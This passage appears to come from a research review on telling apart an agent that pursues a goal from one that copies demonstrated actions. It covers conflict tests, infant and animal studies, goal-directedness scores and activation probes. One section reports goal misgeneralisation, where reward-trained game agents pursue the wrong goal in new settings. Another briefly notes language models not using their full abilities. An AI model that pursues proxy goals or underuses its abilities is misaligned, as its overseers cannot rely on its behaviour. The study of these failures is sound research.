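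The collapse may also come from unfamiliar input. In the training data a comment followed every completed subgoal, so the network never saw a history with completed subgoals and no comments. It might fail on such input even if it has learned which object to fetch. *Is Feedback All You Need?* replaced the comments at test time with a constant placeholder and found that agents could still benefit from having had feedback in training, which suggests that dependence on live comments is avoidable. That study used recordings of a random policy and gave partial credit for subgoals, so it isn't clear which difference from FOSSIL matters. Leaving the comments out of a random half of the training trajectories would train the network on histories without them. If the agent still collapsed without comments, it would be using them as hints.

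### Rules written by a language model

In other experiments, agents with language did better than agents without it. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that get no language feedback from outside. After the agent makes some attempts, a language model compares the best with the worst and writes a rule, such as "go south on red cells". The agent then keeps learning with the rule as a guide, and the cycle repeats.

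For simple agents that store an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to expect after taking action a in state s, the rule enters through the choice of the next action in the learning update, which maximises

Q(s, a) + λ log π_rule(a | s)

Here π_rule(a | s) is the probability that the language model gives the action when the rule is in its prompt, and λ sets the rule's weight. Suppose that on a red cell the agent's estimates are 0.35 for east and 0.30 for south, the language model gives east a probability of 0.1 and south 0.7, and λ is 0.25. The totals are −0.23 for east and 0.21 for south, so the rule changes the agent's choice from east to south. The agent could still choose east if experience raised its estimate for east enough.

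Srivastava and colleagues tested this in mazes where some cells are red or blue and the colour indicates the best direction. In the first maze, the rule did not speed up learning. In a new maze with the same colour code, the agent with rules learned faster than an ordinary learner, but the ordinary learner couldn't see the colours, so it lacked information as well as language. A better control could see the colours and learned a linear formula that included them. It was ahead of the agent with rules early in the new maze but converged more slowly. When the researchers changed the meaning of the colours, the linear learner failed to recover, whereas the agent with rules adapted. A more flexible learner without language might have converged as quickly and adapted too, so the result may reflect the limits of a linear formula.

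The comparison is more closely matched in a task where a robot arm lifts a heavy paper bag that may tear if held by the handles. The baseline saw the same images and received the same reward signal as the agent with rules. Over 20 training runs, the agent with rules reached higher rewards. It also adapted faster to a new bag in a new place, with rules such as grasping the bottom of the object. But it had access to a pretrained vision-language model, which already has concepts like "bottom" and "handle", while the baseline had to learn everything it needed from pixels.

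To test whether the content of a rule matters, the researchers produced corrupted rules, for example by presenting bad attempts to the language model as good ones. Agents with corrupted rules did worse than agents with correct ones, so content does affect learning. But this comparison overstates how much a correct rule helps, because a false rule can do harm. In the maze, corrupted rules slowed the agent down compared with having no rule. Text can also shift behaviour even when it is wrong. In a number-signalling game, corrupted rules made the agent's conventions more like people's than no rule did.

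The study lacks an agent whose summary of its experience is just as abstract but not in words. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that a learned code would need training on many variants of a task before it meant anything, while a language model supplies ready-made abstractions for a single task. The agents also keep their rules during testing, so these experiments don't show what would remain in the policy without them.

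### Human descriptions and compressed programs

An older study, *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), did include abstract, non-linguistic training signals. Its agents had to uncover the red tiles on a 4 × 4 board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People made some of the boards by guessing the colour of one covered tile after another, aiming for a board that followed a very simple rule. Other boards came from a neural network that had learned the statistics of the human boards. People do better on the human boards, whereas an ordinary agent does better on the machine boards, even after training only on human ones.

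The researchers then gave the agent a second task during training, which was to predict a vector that represented the hidden board. In different runs the vector came from:

- the board itself, tile by tile;
- literal text that listed the row and column of every red tile;
- descriptions by people, who wrote about things like lines, shapes and letters;
- a program that draws the board with basic moves such as "forward" and "turn left";
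- a program that can also call on a library of routines, which an algorithm had built up by storing fragments that recur in many programs.

| Second training task | Where the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | Machine boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Literal text | Machine boards |
| Human descriptions | Human boards |
| Programs without a library | No significant difference |
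| Programs with a library | Human boards |

The literal text and the human descriptions were both in English and went through the same encoder. The literal text specified every board completely, so the human descriptions can't have helped by containing more information. They differ from the literal text by compressing the board further into reusable concepts, and the library compresses programs in the same way. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the level of abstraction matters more than the medium.

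The agents received no descriptions at test time, so training had stored the effect in their weights. But the descriptions were not feedback, since they were the same whatever the agent did. Agents trained with human descriptions did better than the ordinary agent only on human boards. They did worse on machine boards, where people's concepts don't fit.

### Judgements without sentences

An agent can improve on behavioural cloning without feedback in sentences. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a DeepMind study, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) started with an agent trained to imitate people carrying out each other's requests in a simulated 3D house. Raters watched recordings and marked moments when the agent moved closer to its goal or further from it. They made about 5.1 million marks, each only positive or negative.

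A second network learned to give every moment t of an episode a utility U(t). For two moments t₁ and t₂ with only positive marks between them, training minimised

−log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This pushes the later utility above the earlier one, or below it for negative marks. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with the change in U at each step as its reward, while continuing to clone the human recordings.

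In live sessions judged by the human participants, the agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the success rate of humans in the same role. On a task that involved putting one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the clone, whose score had stopped improving with further training. It also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters. Unlike the FOSSIL results, these scores were achieved without feedback at test time.

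Abramson and colleagues did not train a clone on the extra rollouts, so practice may account for part of the gain. They also did not train an agent on feedback written as sentences, and such an agent might have done even better. An agent they trained with hand-written rewards for six test tasks did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave it their own instructions, so the range of behaviour the feedback covers matters as well as its format.

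### What could reconcile the findings

Feedback, whether in words or another form, may help by directing the network to the variables that matter. In FOSSIL, the mission already stated the goal, but the clone lacked a signal of when it was making progress. Numbers provided that signal as well as sentences did, and so did positive and negative marks in the DeepMind study. On the tile boards, the useful variables were patterns such as lines and shapes. Human descriptions and programs with a library picked out these patterns, but a complete list of coordinates did not.

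The language bottleneck results fit this account, but they also fit the explanation that the advantage comes from what a pretrained model already knows. For example, an agent can use a rule about the bottom of a bag only if it can find the bottom. If this explanation is right, words help because they let the agent use knowledge from outside the task, and an equally abstract code not linked to that knowledge would do less well.

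An investigator could distinguish the two accounts by comparing the agent given sentences with one given the arbitrary codes from the beginning of this section, using different amounts of training data. If words only carry information, the agent with codes should start behind because it has to learn what each code refers to, but it should catch up with more data. If the agent with sentences keeps its lead on new kinds of object however much data both receive, the lead more likely comes from the language model's knowledge. A third agent could use the same sentences with an untrained text encoder. If it did no better than the agent with codes, that would suggest that the lead comes from pretrained knowledge rather than the structure of the sentences.

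## Behavioural tests that separate the goal from the copied action

An agent can beat a fair clone, and even need real sentences to learn from, but still turn left only because it has always turned left. You can't tell this from its scores as long as the key stays in the left arm, because "turn left" and "go to the red key" produce the same behaviour there. A conflict test makes them produce different behaviour, and the simplest one for the corridor puts the red key in the right arm. An agent that follows the key then turns right, while one that repeats the copied action turns left.

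Some agents will neither pursue the goal nor repeat the copied action, but instead spin at the junction or push against the wall. They have probably met something too unfamiliar to handle. This isn't evidence for either rule, so the investigator should count such cases separately. Tests on unseen combinations, such as the yellow ball in FOSSIL, are not conflict tests, because no copied action conflicts with the goal.

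The position of the key has to be new to both policies. Otherwise, the agent may turn right only because its training covered that case and the clone's didn't. A fairer test would put the key in a third arm straight ahead, where no key appeared during either policy's training.

### Four ways to create the conflict

| Change | In the corridor | An agent that follows the red key | An agent that copies the action |
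|---|---|---|---|
| Change the means, keep the goal | The key is in another arm | Goes to the other arm | Turns left |
| Change the goal, keep the means | The left arm holds a blue ball, and there is no red key | Leaves the ball alone | Turns left and picks up the ball |
| Block the usual route | A crate closes the left arm, but a side passage leads round it | Takes the side passage | Pushes against the crate |
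| Make the outcome worthless | Red keys now cost a point | Stops fetching the key | Turns left as before |

No single change is enough, because the crate doesn't detect an agent whose subgoal is the end of the left arm, and moving the key doesn't detect one whose goal is any key.

Both policies also need to be capable of passing the test. The investigator can check this beforehand by placing each policy next to the key in its new position and seeing whether it picks the key up. A clone that has only seen keys against the left-hand wall might fail the test because it doesn't recognise a key anywhere else.

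### Swapping the objects

Psychologists studied the same ambiguity in infants decades ago. The standard design comes from a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, described in the review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*. Infants aged six and nine months repeatedly watched a hand reach for and grasp one of two objects, until they lost interest and looked away sooner. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. In one test event the hand reached to a new place for the same object, and in the other it reached to the same place for the other object. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object, as if the change of object surprised them more than the change of path. Nine-month-olds didn't show this pattern when a rod about the size of an arm touched the object instead of a hand.

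The infant resembles a behaviourally cloned agent, since it has watched demonstrations in which the place and the object always went together. With a trained policy, the investigator can read off the probability of each action instead of measuring looking times. The swap is still worth keeping, because if the investigator only moves the key, one arm is empty and an agent that heads for whichever arm contains something will pass. If a red key and a blue ball swap places, the agent has to tell them apart.

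Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, later reached the opposite conclusion by measuring where infants looked before the reach was complete. They tried to replicate a 2012 study in which 11-month-olds had looked ahead to the old object in its new place. Across five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds, the infants looked ahead to the old location 311 times and to the old object 189 times. In the experiment closest to the original procedure, the counts were 66 and 44, although the infants' average rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). A second laboratory, which tested 11-month-olds, also found no anticipation based on the goal.

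These results don't overturn the 1998 finding, because surprise after an event and prediction before it may draw on different knowledge. But they show that the same swap can lead to different conclusions depending on what the experimenter measures. This can also happen with a neural network if one part chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going, so the investigator should specify the measure in advance. Tests of the abstraction claim should measure the agent's actions, because the claim is about its choices.

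### Failed attempts

In 1995 Andrew Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something, for example trying to pull apart a toy dumb-bell but letting a hand slip off one end. Although these infants had never seen the completed act, they pulled the dumb-bell apart about as often as infants who had watched a successful demonstration, and far more often than infants who had seen neither attempt. Meltzoff concluded that they had understood what the adult was trying to do.

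Chi-Tai Huang, Cecilia Heyes and Tony Charman questioned this in 2002. They found that infants completed the acts as often after seeing the relevant parts close together as after seeing a failed attempt. A toy that comes apart encourages pulling, and the demonstration may only have drawn attention to the right parts.

For a policy, the equivalent is a set of recordings in which the demonstrator reaches for the key and drops it every time. A behavioural clone minimises its loss by dropping the key too. An agent that learns from these recordings but holds on to the key has done more than copy, provided that random variation in its actions doesn't produce the same success and the comments don't describe the missing step. A comment such as "you let go too early" would give the agent the correction directly.

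### The lamp, the forehead and the wall

In 2002, György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested when infants copy an adult's method. 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Of those who saw her do this with her hands free on the table, 69% later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who saw her using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers took this to mean that the infants thought she must have had a reason for using her forehead when her hands were free, but had no choice when she was holding the blanket.

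Markus Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that posture could explain the result. An infant who leans forward to touch a lamp with its head has to put its hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had hers on the table, so the infants could match her posture. When the adult's hands were free but off the table, the infants seldom copied the head touch. Miriam Beisert and colleagues argued in 2012 that the blanket had distracted the infants.

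The experimenters had meant to change the reason for an action, but they had also changed its appearance. A study with animated blocks controlled appearance more closely. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, Hernik and Southgate (2012) showed nine-month-olds a red block that moved to the only object on the screen. In one group, the block had to go round a wall to reach the object. In a control group, it followed the same curved path with no wall. A second object then appeared, and the block approached either the new object or the old one in a new place.

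| What the infants had seen | Looking time, new object | Looking time, old object in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| A detour round a wall | 10.8 s | 7.4 s |
| The same path without a wall | 5.1 s | 6.0 s |
| A shorter wall (second experiment) | 7.6 s | 9.7 s |

Only the detour round the full wall made infants look longer at the new object (12 of 16 did, compared with 7 of 16 without a wall). The third group's results show that having a wall somewhere in the scene isn't enough to produce this effect. At least to an infant, then, repeated movement to the only available object is weak evidence of a goal. It is stronger evidence when the path makes sense only as a way of reaching that object.

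An investigator can use both designs in the corridor. In the recordings, a crate forces the demonstrator to take the side passage to the key, and in the test the crate is gone. A policy that still takes the side passage has copied the demonstrator's route, while one that walks straight to the key has adapted. Removing the crate also changes what the policy sees, so the investigator should vary the obstacle, using a closed gate in some tests and a hole in the floor in others, and include cases where a visible obstacle blocks nothing.

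### Making the outcome worthless

Outcome devaluation comes from research on animal learning. In experiments published in 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while another kind arrived for free. Then, while the rats could not press the lever, they paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the rats learned to avoid that food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

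The rats received no food in the last stage because, if the sickening food had followed each press, they could have learned that pressing was bad without thinking of the food beforehand. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever gives this food and that this food makes them ill.

Adams reported in 1982 that the effect disappeared after much longer training, and the rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Researchers still dispute how readily long training produces habits, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce this shift in people.

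A version for trained policies could run as follows.

1. Both policies learn to fetch a red key in some corridors and a blue key in others.
2. In a separate room with no corridor, both learn that red keys now cost a point and that blue keys are unchanged.
3. Both return to the corridors, with rewards and comments switched off, and the investigator counts how often they fetch each key.

Step 2 is harder with a network than with a rat. A policy with fixed weights can learn about the red keys only if it carries a memory from the room to the corridor. Otherwise it needs more training in the room, which may change all of its behaviour, including how readily it picks things up. The blue key controls for this. A clone learns from actions rather than rewards, so it would need demonstrations in which someone avoids red keys.

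If an agent fetches fewer red keys but as many blue ones as before, that is strong evidence in its favour. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may track the red key into any arm by any route, which satisfies the abstraction claim, but have no way to update the key's value.

### Reward-trained agents with the wrong goal

Training by reward can also leave the goal ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by reward in simple video games and then ran what were in effect conflict tests. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The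 researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

Their other environments separated different pairs of cues:

- Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), so it had learned the colour more than the shape.
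- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though half of them were useless.

The maze agent is the most instructive for the abstraction claim. The mazes differed, so no fixed sequence of turns would have reached the corner every time. The agent's choices depended on the corner, which stayed the same across many routes, and not on the cheese. Language feedback could produce the mistake with the keys. If a commentator praises every key the agent picks up, the praise rewards a subgoal, and the agent may go on pursuing it when it no longer helps.

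Langosco and colleagues also used a conflict test to choose between two wrong goals. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. The researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "run right". The network's critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, suggested instead that the goal was to reach the wall. It gave the highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference over 950 images.

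Raw success rates can hide whether an agent is pursuing the goal. In *CoinRun*-style levels, an agent may hit the coin on its way past. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the game, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A more informative measure is how often the agent changes course for the coin, or its success rate minus that of a policy that cannot see the coin.

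Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. Agents in the maze needed more variation, and kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region.

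None of these agents learned from language, and all of them played small games, but their results are still relevant to both claims. An agent that goes beyond imitation can learn to follow the wrong cue, and a little variety in the training situations may matter more than the kind of training. If comments led the feedback-trained agent into even a few corridors with the key on the right, a fair comparison requires training the clone on those corridors too.

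### A number for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score based on prediction. A policy is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis "it is pursuing this goal" predicts its actions better than chance. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Let U be the utility of an outcome, a number that says how well it meets the goal. The hypothesis has to allow for imperfect agents, so it predicts

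π_β(a | h) = exp(β E[U | a, h]) / Σ_b exp(β E[U | b, h])

where E[U | a, h] is the expected utility of action a after history h, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always chooses the best. This family makes the fewest further assumptions for each level of success, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. For one decision between |A| actions, the score of a policy π is

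MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(a | h) − log(1/|A|) ]

with the average taken over the situations the policy meets and the actions it chooses. For longer tasks, the score adds up the decisions, and E[U | a, h] has to include the agent's later choices.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse and a piece of cheese, an example with the same structure as the corridor. Suppose the key is equally likely to be in either arm, U is 1 if the agent gets it and −1 if not, and the agent turns towards the key 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, because 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so MEG is 0.19. An agent that always turns towards the key scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

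The table gives scores for five policies. In the last column, the hypothetical goal is to be in the left arm.

| Policy | Goal "get the key", key always left | Goal "get the key", key on either side | Goal "be in the left arm", key on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Turns left 90% of the time | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Turns towards the key 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
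| Always turns towards the key | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always turns away from the key | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

When the key is always on the left, the policy that ignores the key still gets a perfect score for pursuing it. MEG describes behaviour in the situations the policy encounters, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing those situations can change the score. MEG therefore needs data from the conflict test and can't replace it.

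The bottom row is correct, though it looks like a mistake, because an agent that reliably avoids the key is as predictable from the key's location as one that reliably fetches it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative when the policy does worse than a random one.

The last column raises a more serious problem. In this corridor, "be in the left arm" is nearly the same as "turn left", and any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to perform its own actions. So the investigator must choose outcomes that are distinct from the moves. If a side passage also leads into the left arm, being in that arm counts as an outcome, because the agent can get there by more than one sequence of actions.

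MEG can also be used to search many possible utilities for the best fit. In a 4 × 10 grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to a strip. The score for the official goal fell because more policies now reached it by accident. The best-fit score stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the strip, which a narrower goal described better. Such a search might reveal that an agent trained to fetch keys fetches only those near the door. However, it requires being able to run other policies in the environment, and the calculation may be intractable for large tasks.

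### Failing and not trying

A low score on a conflict test could mean that the agent isn't pursuing the key or that it can't get it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues developed a measure that separates these two explanations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) explains that Everitt's team first estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled environments and then computes the best behaviour those capabilities allow. The team applied this idea to large language models and found that most didn't make full use of their abilities.

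For the corridor, one way to put this into a number is

(success achieved − success with random turns) / (best success with these abilities − success with random turns)

Two agents with the same success rate can score 0 and 1. Suppose a clone always turns left, and picks up the key 60% of the time when placed beside it. If the key is on the left and right equally often, the clone succeeds in 30% of rollouts. Random turns would also give 30%, so it scores 0. A second agent always turns towards the key, but picks it up only 30% of the time when placed beside it. It also succeeds in 30% of rollouts. Random turns would give it 15%, and 30% is the best it can do, so it scores 1.

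The estimate of ability is the weak point. If an agent doesn't try when placed next to the key, the investigator will underestimate what it can do and overestimate how hard it tries in the full task. Using several different ability tests makes this error less likely.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well a formal model fits a system, and the result depends heavily on which model is chosen.

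Some of their examples are less damaging than they seem. If the grid contains no cheese, or the cheese is a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every strategy is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese. MEG is zero in these cases because the hypothesis predicts no better than chance, and zero is the correct result because the situation provides no evidence. The remedy is to choose situations in which the hypotheses predict different actions.

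They also point out that computing what an agent should do becomes very hard when several agents respond to each other. Two mice competing for one piece of cheese each have to reason about the other's reasoning. An agent alone in a corridor doesn't have this problem, but a household robot working alongside people would.

Their objection about granularity is more fundamental. A mouse that goes for the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. Similarly, an agent that picks up a red key may have the goal "hold the red key", "hold any key" or "hold anything red". No list of tests rules out every finer description of the goal. Infant researchers face the same problem. Spaepen and Spelke (2007), in *Will any doll do?*, designed six experiments to test whether 12-month-olds take a reach to be directed at one particular object, at a narrow category such as orange dump trucks,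 or at a broader one.

Alexis Bellot and colleagues derived a related limit mathematically in 2025. They assumed that an agent acts on an internal model of the world and worked out how much its past behaviour reveals about what it will do in new environments. Past behaviour narrows the possibilities but generally doesn't reduce them to one. For example, an agent that fetches red keys because they open doors and one that fetches them because they earn praise may act identically until they enter a corridor without a commentator.

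### Does comparing an agent with its clone ask for less?

Testing the abstraction claim arguably doesn't require a universal scale of goal-directedness. The investigator can name a few rival rules before the test, give the agent and its behavioural clone the same conflict situations, and report which rule best predicts each one's behaviour.

Suppose two rules could explain a policy's turns, "go to the key" and "turn left", each with a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each junction. In ten rollouts with the key on the right, the agent goes right seven times and left three times. Each right turn is nine times as likely under the key rule, and each left turn is nine times as likely under the other, so the agent's turns are 9⁷⁻³, or about 6,600, times as likely under the key rule. If the behavioural clone goes right twice and left eight times, its turns are about 530,000 times as likely under "turn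 left". This comparison distinguishes the two policies without a general definition of goals.

But the key rule may have won only because "turn left" fits so badly. The probability of the agent's exact sequence of turns is 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.00048 under the key rule and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.00098 under a coin toss. Random turning explains the agent's choices about twice as well as the key rule, even though the key rule beat "turn left" by thousands to one. The comparison has to include random choice, and the slip rates should be estimated from separate data or fitted the same way for every rule. MEG already includes a comparison with chance, so it is worth reporting next to the odds.

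With that correction, the reply answers much of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, and they themselves accept such measures as tools if researchers state the assumptions. Others can check a claim about behaviour such as "this agent's turns follow the key's location, and its clone's turns don't". Each finer description is a further rival that needs its own test, as when Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape. The investigator can stop at the level of detail that the abstraction claim specifies.

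The reply is weaker against the limit that Bellot and colleagues describe. A rule that best predicts the agent's turns in corridors with crates and third arms may still fail in an untested setting, and the comparison can't select a rule that isn't on the list. For example, if the commentator's camera always hangs over the arm that holds the key, "go where the camera is" predicts every turn as well as "go to the key". Separating these two rules requires another conflict test, with the key in one arm and the camera over another.

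## Reading goals from the agent's internal activations

Two goals that call for the same actions in every test, such as reaching the key and reaching the arm under the camera, may still be represented differently inside the network. An investigator can look for the difference with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from the network's internal activations (the numbers its units produce as it processes an input). A probe can show that the network contains information about the goal, but the interventions in the next section are needed to show that the agent uses this information when it acts.

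### Training a probe

Suppose one arm of the corridor holds a red key and the other a blue ball, and the agent has to fetch one of them in each episode.

1. The policy runs in many layouts, and the investigator records one activation vector e per step, always from the same layer. In a transformer, the usual place is the residual stream, a running vector to which every layer adds its output.
2. Each vector gets two labels, the goal g of that episode and the action a that the agent takes next.
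3. A linear probe learns to predict the goal as softmax(We + b). A small non-linear probe does the same with one hidden layer, softmax(W₂ max(0, W₁e)), which lets it combine features.
4. Two more probes of the same kinds learn to predict the action.
5. The investigator scores all four probes on layouts that were absent from their training data. Holding out single steps isn't enough, because neighbouring steps of one rollout produce almost the same vector.

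The policy's weights stay fixed while the probes are trained. The probes' labels also have to vary. If an agent's goal is always the red key, g has only one value, so the probe needs a different target relevant to that goal, such as which arm the red key is in.

### When the goal and the action coincide

Suppose the red key is on the left and the blue ball on the right in every recording, and the network encodes only the turn it is about to make. A goal probe will still score 100%, because "left" always goes with "red key". If the investigator swaps the objects in half of the episodes, all four combinations of goal and turn become equally frequent, and the probe scores 50% on the same network. If the key is on the left in 80% of episodes, the probe scores 80%. A goal probe therefore has to beat the accuracy of predicting the goal from the action alone, which may be far above 50%.

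This problem can arise with any abstract label. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes that read the value of a position (the reward still to come) from an agent that pushes boxes around a maze. According to the paper, some of these probes probably count the squares the agent will step on, which almost fully determines the value.

Even when the four combinations are balanced, a non-linear probe can decode a goal that the network does not encode. The network might encode only where the two objects are and which way the agent will turn. If the key is on the left and the agent is about to turn left, it must be after the key, and the probe can learn to make this inference itself.

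Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, met a similar problem when looking for traces of the routes that a language model does not choose. In one test, identifying the chosen route revealed the unchosen target by elimination. Sion then built pairs of tasks that had the same choice, the same candidates and the same internal vectors for those candidates, but a different unchosen route continued in each. A decoder that receives only what the two tasks share must give the same answer in both, so it can be right at most half the time. Sion's probe scored 52.1%, which is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.18).

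For the corridor, a similar pair has both the key and the ball in the left arm. Whichever object is the goal, the agent sees the same layout and makes the same moves until it gets close to them. Up to that point, if the activations encode only the layout and the moves, a probe for the goal will be exactly 50% accurate. Each member of the pair should be scored separately, because a probe with no information about the goal can get 50% of whole pairs right, rather than the expected 25%, by always giving different answers for the two members.

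### Information beyond the observation and the action

What matters for the abstraction claim is how much the activations reveal about the goal beyond what the observation and the action already reveal. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how to estimate a quantity of this kind. Let B be the baseline, here the current observation and the action, and let V be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. The lowest average loss with which a probe from the family can predict the goal G from B is

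H_V(G | B) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(G | B) ]

and the contribution of the activations E is

I_V(E → G | B) = H_V(G | B) − H_V(G | B, E)

One probe receives B and the activations, another receives B and zeros, and the difference in their performance is the activations' contribution. If the action matches the goal in 80% of episodes and the observation adds nothing, the probe with only B has a loss of 0.72 bits. Activations that contain only the action leave the loss at 0.72, so they contribute zero, even though an ordinary probe would predict the goal from them with 80% accuracy. Activations that completely reveal the goal reduce the loss to zero, so they contribute 0.72 bits.

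Restricting the probes to a particular family is essential. The network computes its activations from the history, so a probe of unlimited power that already had the whole history could never gain anything from them. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a code that assigns every sentence its own integer, which preserves all the information in the sentence but in a form no simple probe could use. With a limited probe, the result measures the information that is easy to read from the activations.

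If the prompt contains an instruction such as "fetch the red key", the goal is trivial to decode. B already determines the goal, so the activations can't add any information about it. Leaving the instruction out of B doesn't help, because any network that carries the words forward in its activations then gets a high score, including a clone that always turns left regardless of the instruction.

One way around this is to indicate the same goal with cues that are unrelated on the surface. In some episodes a sentence names the key, and in others the agent passes a locked red door that only the red key opens. If a probe trained on the sentence episodes also works in the door episodes, the network's activations for the two cues must have something in common. A probe on the raw input would fail this test because the words and the door share no features.

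### Controls for a high score

The same probes should also run on three comparison inputs.

| Where the probe runs | What an equally high score there would mean |
|---|---|
| The behavioural clone | Imitation was enough to produce the information. |
| The same network before any training | The architecture passes the information on, even with random weights. |
| The raw input | The goal was readable before the network did anything. |

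If the agent started from a pretrained language model, that original model is another comparison, because the goal may have been readable from its activations before any training on language feedback or behavioural cloning.

The comparison with the clone matters most here, because imitation can produce goals that a probe can read. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict the actions and next observations of simulated agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The recordings contained no rewards or goal labels. A linear probe identified which of four subgoals was current about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from the middle of the network onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing. The probe also assigned more probability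 to the correct subgoal later in a rollout, when the moves had revealed more of it. A probe score of 50% for a feedback-trained agent would therefore be notable only if its clone scored lower.

A powerful probe can also reach a high score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag from a set of 45, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

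| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large non-linear one could have learned almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced this problem, but dropout, the most popular way to regularize such probes, did not.

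In the corridor, random labels need to be assigned to something that recurs in the test data, such as each square the agent can stand on. Assigning a random goal to each layout would be useless, because the test layouts are new and every probe would score 50% on them.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a more targeted control. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when the researchers insert them into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled versions. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

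The equivalent for goals is to shuffle the goal labels among steps with the same action. This preserves only what the action reveals about the goal, so a probe that scores higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones is using other information about the goal.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks. It reports a method that scored 74.5% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank this method as the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since a network that represents each word distinctly already provides most of what the control task needs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the standard correction. It seems best to treat low selectivity as a warning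 about the probe, and to use the clone and the untrained network to find out what training contributed.

### Training a probe in some conditions and testing it in others

Unlike these controls, cross-condition decoding directly tests whether the agent encodes the goal in an abstract format, one that stays the same when the action changes. The investigator trains the goal probe only on episodes where the agent turns left and tests it only on episodes where the agent turns right, then does the reverse and averages the scores.

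The results can differ sharply from those of an ordinary probe. Suppose all four combinations of goal and turn are equally common, and the agent always goes to its goal object. The table gives the accuracies of goal probes on four idealised networks.

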